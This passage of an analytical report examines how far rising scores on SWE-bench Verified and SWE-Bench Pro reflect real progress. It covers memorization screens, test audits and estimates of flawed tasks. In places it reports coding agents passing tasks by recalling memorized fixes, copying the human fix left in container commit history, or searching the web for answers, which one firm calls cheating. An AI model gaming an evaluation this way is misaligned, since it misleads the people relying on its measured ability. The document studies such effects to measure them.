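so familiarity would explain all of it. The control does make it unlikely that the alterations cost 11 points on any set of tasks, since that would be 12 of the 19 tasks solved. It is too small to exclude a proportional loss. A fall of 24%, as on Verified, would have cost four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The tasks that GPT-5.4-mini did solve were probably the easiest, where the issue leads almost directly to the bug and the surrounding names matter less. The researchers also ran this control on only one small model.

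The alterations still made GPT-5.4-mini take 8% more actions on the new tasks, compared with 76% more on Verified. Chen and colleagues note that the extra work was greater in long-standing, widely used projects. This fits their view that the models rely on familiar names, but it does not show whether the models had memorized the fixes or simply knew the projects well.

Another of their experiments suggests that general knowledge or plain difficulty plays a part. They renamed and altered Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, three projects outside the 12 in SWE-bench, and asked the models 144 questions about how the code works. Memorized SWE-bench fixes could not have helped with those questions, yet GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and DeepSeek's from 72.97 to 72.42. A cleaner way to isolate memorized fixes would be to alter tasks from the SWE-bench projects that are newer than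 a model's training data, because the model can know a project such as Django well without having seen its recent fixes.

DeepSeek led GPT 5.1 by 28.2 points on the original repositories and by 30.6 on the altered ones, so disrupting familiarity did not shrink its lead. GPT-5.4-mini led the older GPT 5.1 by 2.2 points on the original repositories but trailed it by 0.6 on the altered ones. Apparent progress that small can therefore depend on familiar names.

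The experiment included none of the strongest models. GPT 5.1 scored 44.6%, well below the 69.0% that Vals AI measured for the earlier GPT-5 on the same scaffold, so the default settings probably lowered its score. DeepSeek scored highest and lost least, which might mean that stronger agents can make up for unfamiliar names by exploring. However, the Claude models that later reproduced the most memorized code in Meta's E2E-SWE study are much stronger than any model tested here, and the experiment did not measure how much they would lose.

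### Other altered tasks

Chen and colleagues cite two other projects that alter SWE-bench tasks. *Saving SWE-Bench* rewrites them to resemble more realistic requests, and *RepoMirage* changes the repositories so that the tasks appear harder. Both test more than memory, so a lower score on them would not measure contamination.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, describes a test for memorization on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in research papers. Anthropic found the text of most of the question-answer pairs in its training data. It then had people alter 100 items by hand so that the remembered answer would be wrong, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest.

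Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so exposure to most of a benchmark does not necessarily raise the score much. However, Anthropic had removed the matching images from its training data, and an answer may be hard to memorize without its chart. Variants of exactly equal difficulty are also hard to write. Anthropic left the results for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of the card because it found many of the images in its training data and could not make enough equivalent variants.

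### Anthropic's memorization screen

For code, Anthropic kept the tasks as they were and removed those that its models seemed to have memorized. The company filters benchmark material out of its training data, but it still found signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with tasks in nine programming languages. It screened all three in the same way:

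1. An auditor based on Claude compares each patch that a model wrote with the gold patch and gives it a memorization probability between 0 and 1. Signs include code that matches word for word where other approaches exist, and comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told the auditor to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
2. A separate rule flags patches that share long stretches of comments with the gold patch.
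3. If any attempt by any of the models triggers a flag, the task counts as possibly memorized for all of them.
4. Anthropic removes the flagged tasks and recalculates each model's score on the rest. It repeats this with cutoffs across the whole range from 0 to 1.

With a cutoff of 1, the memorization screen removes no tasks, so the scores equal the published ones. Lower cutoffs remove more tasks, and the scores vary erratically once fewer than about 30 remain. At Anthropic's reference cutoff of 0.7, the screen removes 8–15% of each benchmark, which is 40 to 75 tasks on Verified and 58 to 110 of the 731 on Pro. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 then narrows by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

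That conclusion is too strong as worded, because the same curves contain evidence that memory helped. Adding the flagged tasks back left Mythos Preview's score about level but lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult tasks that the older models could not solve.

The published figures allow an estimate of how much this could matter. Let L be the lead on all tasks, f the share of tasks that the screen removes, and d the number of points by which the lead narrows. The lead on the remaining tasks is L − d, and these make up a share 1 − f of the benchmark. The flagged tasks therefore contribute

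L − (1 − f)(L − d)

points to the total lead. The contribution is largest when f is 15% and d is 3.5, so the table below uses those values for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Lead | Most that flagged tasks can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 points | 4.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 points | 6.6 points |
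| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |

Even if Mythos Preview owed its whole advantage on the flagged tasks to memory, about 8 of the 13 points on Verified and 18 of the 24 on Pro would remain. Memory probably accounts for less than that whole advantage. In one case Anthropic describes, the patch reproduced the exact helper functions of the human fix, but the model had already worked out, built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the original.

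### Objections to the screen

The choice of tasks to remove could undermine the analysis. Anthropic calls its rule conservative because it also removes tasks that the older models may have memorized. But if Opus 4.6 passed a task from memory and Mythos Preview failed it, removing the task increases Mythos Preview's lead. Removing a task that both models passed also increases the lead slightly, because the same difference in passes is divided by fewer tasks. If the auditor mostly flagged short, easy fixes that every model gets right, the screen would widen the newer model's lead while appearing to correct for memory.

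The published curves count against this. Removing the flagged tasks raised the older models' scores and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead, so those tasks were harder than average for the older models. Contrary to Anthropic's suggestion, the rule is not conservative by design, but in this case it worked against Mythos Preview.

Memorized fixes that the auditor misses are a more serious problem. It can only compare texts, and a more capable model may more often write a remembered fix in its own way. To erase the rest of the lead, undetected memory would have to give Mythos Preview about 41 more tasks than Opus 4.6 on Verified and about 130 more on Pro. On Pro that is more than the total number of tasks flagged, so the auditor would have to be very poor at detecting memorization. Undetected memory is harder to dismiss as an explanation on Verified, where the fixes are short and old. Anthropic also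 cites gains on internal benchmarks that do not appear in any training data, but its discussion of memorization gives no figures for them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said in a footnote that similar screens had flagged some tasks and that the improvement over Opus 4.6 held without them. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz objected that Anthropic had neither named those tasks nor given the score without them, and argued that the margin over GPT-5.5 was therefore not real.

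The complaint about disclosure is fair. The margin of 5.7 points is about 42 tasks, fewer than the 58 to 110 that the Mythos Preview screen removed from Pro, so memory could account for it, but the footnote doesn't show that it did. GPT-5.5 may also have memorized tasks, so a fair comparison would need the same screen on both models. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, which is the one that bears on progress within a family of models. *SWE Atlas* says Anthropic excluded the flagged tasks from its headline numbers, but the footnote that ddxgz quotes says only that the improvement holds when they are excluded.

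### Later models

Anthropic has since published less about memorization. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards. For memorization, the card referred readers to the Mythos Preview card, whose figures do not cover the new model. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 has no separate section on contamination.

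Anthropic's description of SWE-Bench Pro changed over the same months. In April, the company wrote that the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning the answers were not publicly available, although its own screen had just found signs of memorization there. By June, it described the leakage as "reduced". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, makes no claim about leakage on Pro and no longer lists Verified. It includes DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination.

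The missing screens leave only a small part of the recorded rise unexamined. Anthropic's best score on Verified rose by 15.2 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and 13.1 of those points came with Mythos Preview, which the company did screen. The missing screens would matter more if later models reached similar scores with more help from memory. That is possible, since the Claude models reproduced more and more memorized code in E2E-SWE over the same releases, although doing so added little to their pass rates there.

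Endor Labs, a software security company, looked for recalled answers in Fable 5's work on the company's benchmark, which tests whether agents write safe code. It confirmed what it calls cheating on 38 of 200 tasks, the most since it tightened its instructions to the agents, and attributed almost all of it to fixes memorized in training. Fable 5 finished in the middle of the company's table, with 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for secure code. It also ran out of time more often than any other system tested, which lowered its score. Its high rate of recall did not produce a high rank, but we can't tell how many of its passes depended on recall without its score on the other 162 tasks.

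### Overlap with the human solution in SWE Atlas

For *SWE Atlas*, researchers at the data company Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. They chose these projects because AI companies are less likely to train on such code. They also deleted the projects' history and, as a further check, compared the agents' passing patches with the gold patches.

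One of their measures is the Jaccard similarity, the number of added lines that appear in both patches divided by the number of different lines that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of lines that the two patches add. Identical patches score 1. On restructuring tasks the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

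In the restructuring results, the patches share more of their added lines than the third to a half that the researchers inferred. If two patches add the same number of lines, the share of each that also appears in the other is 2J / (1 + J), where J is their Jaccard similarity. This gives 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. The overlap need not come from memory, though. Restructuring often moves existing code, and the moved lines count as added in both patches. About two thirds of the tasks also specify the interface that the new code must have, which can make the patches more alike.

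An average similarity of 0.51 could also hide copied answers, since it would result if a quarter of the patches were exact copies and the rest scored 0.35. *SWE Atlas* rejects widespread copying because copying would produce a cluster of patches near 1, but its tables give only averages. The test-writing result is stronger evidence against copying, because the agents had to write new code and, assuming patches of equal length, shared only about 15–20% of their lines with the human solution. The researchers examined different Claude models on the two kinds of task, so their figures cannot show whether copying grew from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

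The agents had internet access, so the researchers also searched the agents' commands for attempts to look up the answer. Two OpenAI models searched a site that hosts GitHub files, in a total of 4 of 210 trials, and all four trials failed.

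## Audits of the tests in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Faulty tests raise a score through false passes (F in the sum above) and lower it through false fails (N). Most audits check for only one of these errors.

### Wrong patches that the tests accept

The earliest of these audits appeared in *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers examined patches that SWE-agent, an early open-source scaffold, had produced with GPT-4. The grading software had counted 286 tasks of the full benchmark as resolved, and the logs showed that every test had passed on 251 of them. Three of the researchers independently compared those 251 patches with the gold patches.

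| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave the solution away | 82 | 32.7% |
| Wrong fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changes to different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct fix, different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct fix, more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 6.0% |

They considered only the last two groups correct. *SWE-Bench+* gives the corrected score as 3.97% in one place and 5.49% in another, down from 12.47%. The lower figure counts the 35 tasks without confirming logs as failures, and the higher one counts them as correct. On Verified, the same agent passed 112 tasks, but the researchers found that the solution was given away on 37 of them and the patch was wrong or incomplete on 25. Excluding those tasks lowers the score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

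The giveaways are the more doubtful part of that correction. Brand and Denain object to the label "solution leak" because real bug reports often suggest a fix, and many projects ask for one. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the comments below an issue, assuming that models see them, while Brand and Denain describe a set-up where the model sees only the issue's title and body. In any case, every model reads the same issue text, so giveaways can hardly explain why a later model scores higher.

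Excluding only the passes attributed to weak tests would lower the agent's score on Verified by 25 passes, or 5 points. But the hand labels behind such figures can be wrong. In one example from the full benchmark, a Django class needed a method to iterate over its items in reverse order. Aleithan and colleagues labeled the agent's patch wrong because it reversed only the keys of a dictionary, while the gold patch reversed the whole dictionary. In Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, do the same thing.

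In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 accepted patches on Verified from three stronger agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands). They first ran all of each project's own tests, whereas the benchmark runs only those in the files that the pull request changed. This showed that 68 patches had broken something. Counting these as failures lowered the three scores by 4.5 points on average and cut CodeStory's lead over OpenHands from 9.2 points to 7.8.

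They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches. A difference in behaviour is not always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour.

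One of the wrong patches was for a bug that made SymPy raise an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real coordinates and automatic evaluation switched off. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let users create points with imaginary coordinates.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' tests but did not show up in PatchDiff, bringing the total to about 97, or 11% of all accepted patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that these patches inflate scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in their abstract). Given their stated sampling error, the inflation could be about 5 to 8 points. Counting all 51 undecided patches as wrong would raise the estimate to about 18 points, but that would penalize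 agents for not matching choices they were never told about.

Later audits automated more of the work. For *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write more tests and looked for patches whose results on those tests differed from the gold patch's. Two of the researchers reviewed each discrepancy. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. In one task, from the plotting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test only covered data missing from both at once.

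They also repaired the parser, the part of the grading software that reads results from the test log. It had garbled the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines. Together, the new tests and the repaired parser exposed 169 wrong patches and changed 11 of 45 leaderboard rankings. The top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%. The method covers only tasks that at least one agent had passed, about 82% of the benchmark at the time.

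Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger estimate in *SWE-ABS*. They had GPT-5 write tests for code near the fix that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 best agents and lowered the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The earlier UTBoost tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

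The gap between 105 and 2,184 shows how much the count depends on the auditor. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their own new tests, found them too strict on 53 tasks and corrected them. Excluding those tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. Some of the remaining tests may also be stricter than the issue requires. In their main example, a Django issue about passing a database password to another program, 25 patches failed because they did not convert non-text passwords, a case the original tests did not cover.

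In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize this approach because tests modelled on the gold patch can penalize choices that the issue leaves open. In their method, an agent based on GPT-5.5 reads an accepted patch, lists what the issue requires and writes tests for requirements that the patch may have missed. Each test must pass on the gold patch and fail on the accepted patch. A reviewing agent then discards any test for behaviour that the issue does not request.

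On Verified, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on every task with mini-SWE-agent. Their audit refuted 61 of its 805 accepted patches, lowering its score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On three other benchmarks, their audit confirmed only about half of the rejections made by the SWE-ABS method. If the same were true on Verified, the method's 19.8% rejection rate there would fall to about 10%, close to the PatchDiff study's estimate.

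| Audit on Verified | Agents | Average score | Accepted patches judged wrong | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, weak tests only | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 22% | 5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three agents | 58.5% | 11% (estimate) | 6.4 |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Leading agent of December 2024 | 55.0% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Top 30 of December 2025 | 73.6% | 20% | 14.6 |
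| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5% | 7.6% | 6.1 |

The last column matters more than the one before it for measuring progress. From SWE-agent with GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the published score rose by 58.1 points. Excluding the patches that the two audits judged wrong, it rose by 57.0, so false passes would explain about one point of the gain. This figure is rough because the audits used different methods. Applying the strictest audit, SWE-ABS, only to the newer agents would tilt the comparison in the sceptics' favour. The gain from SWE-agent to the top 30 would then fall from 51 points to about 42, and false passes would explain just under a fifth of it.

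### Correct patches that the tests reject

Auditors look for overly strict tests among the tasks that good agents fail. Brand and Denain took the five best submissions of mid-2025 and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid, because the issue was unclear or the tests demanded too much. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They got 10% when they extended the estimate to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved, and settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

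The auditors judged strictly to get an upper limit on how many tasks were invalid. For instance, they counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned a failure with negative hours and the tests also tried negative minutes, which a careful programmer might have handled unprompted.

OpenAI reported a higher number in February 2026. It ran its model o3 on Verified 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks:

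- 49 tasks (35.5%) have narrow tests, which insist on particular details of the implementation and so reject many working solutions.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) have wide tests, which check for features that the description does not mention.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) have other flaws.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. The issue asks that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, use Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue doesn't mention but the test file imports. If an agent's solution has no function by that name, Python stops with an import error before any test can check the diagrams.

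The example of wide tests, sympy-18199, concerns a function called nthroot_mod. Given a, n and p, it looks for numbers x such that x to the power n leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The benchmark's description covers only one issue, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the pull request fixed three separate issues, including the function's lack of support for values of p that are not prime, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

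The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being hard. If its reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. Overly strict tests are probably less common among the other 362 tasks, which o3 passed consistently, but o3 may sometimes have made the choice the tests require by chance. The review did not measure false passes, so it cannot show whether scores on Verified are too high or too low overall.

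Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models found the tests too strict. To check the method, they ran it on tasks that earlier human audits had classified. It flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those that were fine.

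It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. One of them, django-16667, describes a crash when a date field receives an enormous year. The test passes only if the repaired code returns the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. The 30 best public submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

That gap could simply mean that the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the issue left open, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. When the researchers forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected were incomplete fixes. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too. If all of the 61% were correct,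 each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit.

In response to its review, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro instead. The review supports that decision because the best model, at 80.9%, was failing about 96 tasks, many of which were probably among the 82 with flaws. Any further rise would depend heavily on passing unfair tests.

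### A ceiling of 83.6%

If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The slowdown OpenAI had noticed made it look as if scores were approaching such a limit. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *claude mythos system card preview* had also expected one. They had held back an analysis of Verified scores because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100%, and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

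Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *SWE-bench* page, which summarizes Anthropic's figures, this is an average over five runs. The model therefore passed an average of 469.5 of the 500 tasks per run. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside OpenAI's list, it must have passed an average of at least 51.5 of the 82 flawed ones.

The same calculation gives the minimum number of tasks with narrow tests that a model passed. If it passed all 33 flawed tasks of the other kinds, any other flawed tasks it passed must have had narrow tests.

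| Model | Score reported by Anthropic | Fewest flawed tasks passed, of 82 | Fewest tasks with narrow tests passed, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 51 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 62 | 29 |

These figures assume that Anthropic ran all 500 tasks. They show that most of the flawed tasks could be passed, but not how the models passed them.

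### Recall, good guesses and hard tasks

Recall certainly explains some of the passes. GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, had memorized the parameter name edit_only from Django's release notes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's memorization screen flagged between 40 and 75 tasks on Verified. Only the upper part of that range would cover all 51, and the published figures do not show whether the flagged tasks are among OpenAI's 82.

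A model can also guess what a narrow test requires. The test file for pylint-4551 imports get_annotation alongside a function called get_visibility, so a programmer following the project's naming style could well choose the name get_annotation. Aggarwal and Hu found further signs that agents often make the same choices as the developers. In four tasks that human annotators had cleared and nearly all the top submissions passed, the tests require one particular choice among several, such as an exact error message or a certain list order.

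Such guessing relies on knowing a project's habits, which is useful in real maintenance work, but it is hard to distinguish from remembering the fix. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the repository, and comparing the answers across release dates. A model that can supply a detail only after reading the code has probably inferred it.

Some of the 82 tasks were probably just difficult. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and it selected them because an older model had struggled with them. An agent can pass wide tests by being thorough. For example, one that rewrites nthroot_mod to handle every kind of input would pass the sympy-18199 tests without knowing about the other two issues. Thoroughness could account for all 26 tasks with wide tests, but it explains the narrow ones poorly, because there the agent has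 to match a particular detail. Mythos Preview passed at least 18 of the narrow ones, most likely through some mixture of recall and guesswork.

How to interpret the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview depends on which of the three explanations is right. Mythos Preview passed about 65 more tasks per run. If Opus 4.6 had passed none of the 82 flawed tasks, they would account for at least 51 of those 65. But Opus 4.6 very likely passed some, since the top 30 submissions, which average about 75% on the whole benchmark, resolved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have passed about 25 of the 82, and flawed tasks would account for at least 26 of the additional passes, or 5 of the 13 points. Those 5 points would be real improvement if Mythos Preview solved harder problems, but not if it recalled the answers.

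If the newer model guessed better, the gain is misleading in another way. Suppose two models repair pyreverse equally well, but only the newer one names its function get_annotation, as the tests require. The older model's correct patch counts as a failure, so N in the sum is lower for the newer model, and the difference between their scores overstates the difference in skill even though neither score is inflated.

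Aggarwal and Hu found that the median submission in their study lost at most 9 points to overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% on Vals AI's scaffold, 22 points above the average top-30 submission. If it lost no points to such tests, then as a rough estimate, matching the tests better would explain at most 9 of those 22 points, and at least 13 would have some other cause.

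## SWE-Bench Pro: faulty tests, answers left within reach, and the repair

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. It withdrew that recommendation five months later, and by October Pro's makers had repaired or dropped two thirds of its public tasks. Some of the faults raised scores, but more lowered them. Several groups also ran successive models with and without access to the leaked answers, so Pro offers better evidence than Verified about how score inflation changed from one model to the next.

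### A design against contamination

Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) to correct two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified, contamination and short tasks. To reduce contamination, the researchers took all 731 public tasks from 11 projects with copyleft licences, expecting legal risk to keep such code out of commercial training data. They also keep two further sets of tasks private.

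To get longer tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro* leaves out trivial fixes of up to ten lines. The remaining human-written fixes change 107 lines in four files on average, whereas 161 of the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified change only one or two lines. The paper's conference summary says fixes in earlier benchmarks typically change 12 lines in a single file. A long fix is harder to reproduce from memory. *SWE-Bench Pro* also takes at most 100 tasks from any project, so an agent gains less from knowing one project well than on Verified, where Django supplies nearly half the tasks.

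SWE-Bench Pro also tries to make its tests fairer. Each task has a problem statement and a list of requirements written by people who could see the hidden tests. If the solution needs new functions or classes, the task also includes an interface that gives the names the tests expect. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, a website that catalogues books. The requirements name the function to write and specify that the software must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match. An interface would have let correct solutions pass on pylint-4551, the SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import a function that the issue never names.

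Removing the requirements and the interface lowered GPT-5's score from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Some of it probably occurs because the agent is no longer told which cases to handle, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

The copyleft licences were a weak barrier. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, points out that such licences are a legal obstacle, but public code can still reach a training set through forks, mirrors and copies inside other projects. The audit measures how available the material is and does not claim that any model memorized it. Other evidence points to some memorization. OpenAI's probe found only a few weak cases on SWE-Bench Pro, but Anthropic's screen of its own models flagged between 58 and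 110 of the 731 tasks.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The two figures come from very different runs. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. The 80.3% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder, a news site, reported alongside 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5.

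| Run on the public tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort, 50 turns and $2 per task | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, high effort, same limits | 25.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort, main results | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, main results | 43.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's figure | 80.3% |

The first four rows are Scale AI's own runs, all with the same scaffold. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company's public leaderboard, distinguishes runs with a cost cap and 50 turns from runs with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. This difference explains how GPT-5 could score 16 points higher at the same effort. Loosening the limits and raising the effort adds 18.5 points, about a third of the headline rise, without any improvement in the model. Measured from GPT-5's 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points.

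The low starting figure also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument from the gap between Pro and Verified, because the limits caused much of that gap.

Using the same scaffold for every model gives a steadier comparison. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study from Amazon's cloud division, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times on all 731 tasks with their own open-source scaffold. They kept the execution loop and grading the same and adapted only small parts of the interface and prompts to each model family.

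| Model | Score on the common scaffold |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.4% |

The scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are within a point of the published ones, so the published scores do not depend on a secret scaffold. Claude models improved by 24 points from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8, though part of that gain comes from moving from a mid-sized model to a larger one. OpenAI's models improved by 3 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. But the containers in these runs (the packaged copies of each project and its software) still held some of the answers.

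### Two audits of the tests

OpenAI audited Pro as it had audited Verified, with more of the work done by agents:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks.
2. Investigator agents with access to the project examined each flagged task several times. They could run tests and study nearby code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a careful programmer could fill. A researcher then made the final judgment and marked 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
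3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the filter's analysis. They marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are faulty. It sorted the faults into four kinds: tests that require unstated implementation details, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, prompts that mislead the agent, and tests that check too little. Only the last kind produces false passes. The engineers gave it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. The other 180 or so tasks that the engineers counted as faulty have faults that mostly cause correct work to be rejected.

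Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share of faulty tasks could be higher than 30%. Any missed faults are more likely to be false passes, because the filter relied on models' failures and was unlikely to flag a task that every model passed.

As on Verified, agents could still pass some of the "broken" tasks. If they could not pass any of the 180, the highest possible score would be 551 out of 731, or 75.4%. Fable 5 passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of the broken ones, whether by good guesses, recall or retrieval.

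OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro because of this audit. At the time, its own GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's best model by more than 20 points, so the company had an interest in finding faults. Scale AI had the opposite interest, but it later found faults in even more tasks.

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had a language model judge whether agents' solutions to Pro tasks were correct. Compared with the model's judgments, the tests produced about 8% false passes and 24% false fails. Datacurve benefits if customers distrust Pro, and any mistake by the judge counts as a mistake by the tests. Its figures still agree with OpenAI's on the main point, that Pro's tests rejected correct work more often than they accepted wrong work.

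Errors of this kind can shrink the apparent gain between two models. Suppose the tests accept a share *a* of wrong solutions and reject a share *b* of correct ones. An agent that really solves a share T of the tasks then scores

P = T(1 − b) + (1 − T)a

Using Datacurve's figures for *a* and *b* gives P = 0.08 + 0.68T. An agent that solves half the tasks scores 42%, and one that solves 90% scores 69%, so a real gain of 40 points shows up as 27. If Datacurve's figures are shares of all runs, both scores are 16 points below the true solve rates, and the measured gain is still 40 points.

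The formula also cannot give a score above 76%, which Fable 5 exceeded, so the error rates cannot have been the same for every model. The newest agents must have met the tests' unstated demands more often than the 24% figure allows, or found the answers some other way. If *b* falls from one model to the next, the published gain can overstate the real one. For instance, an agent with T at 50% and *b* at 24% scores 42%, and a successor with T at 80% and *b* at 5% scores 77.6%. The real gain is 30 points, but the published gain is almost 36.

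### Answers within reach

Agents on SWE-Bench Pro could copy the human fix from the project's later commit history, which was still in the containers, or from the web, which many evaluators let agents access. Audits of agents' runs attribute about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's to fixes left in the history.

Such percentages are only an upper limit on how much the scores are inflated because, as with recalled answers, the agent might have written the fix without help. A better test is to block access to the answers and run the agent again.

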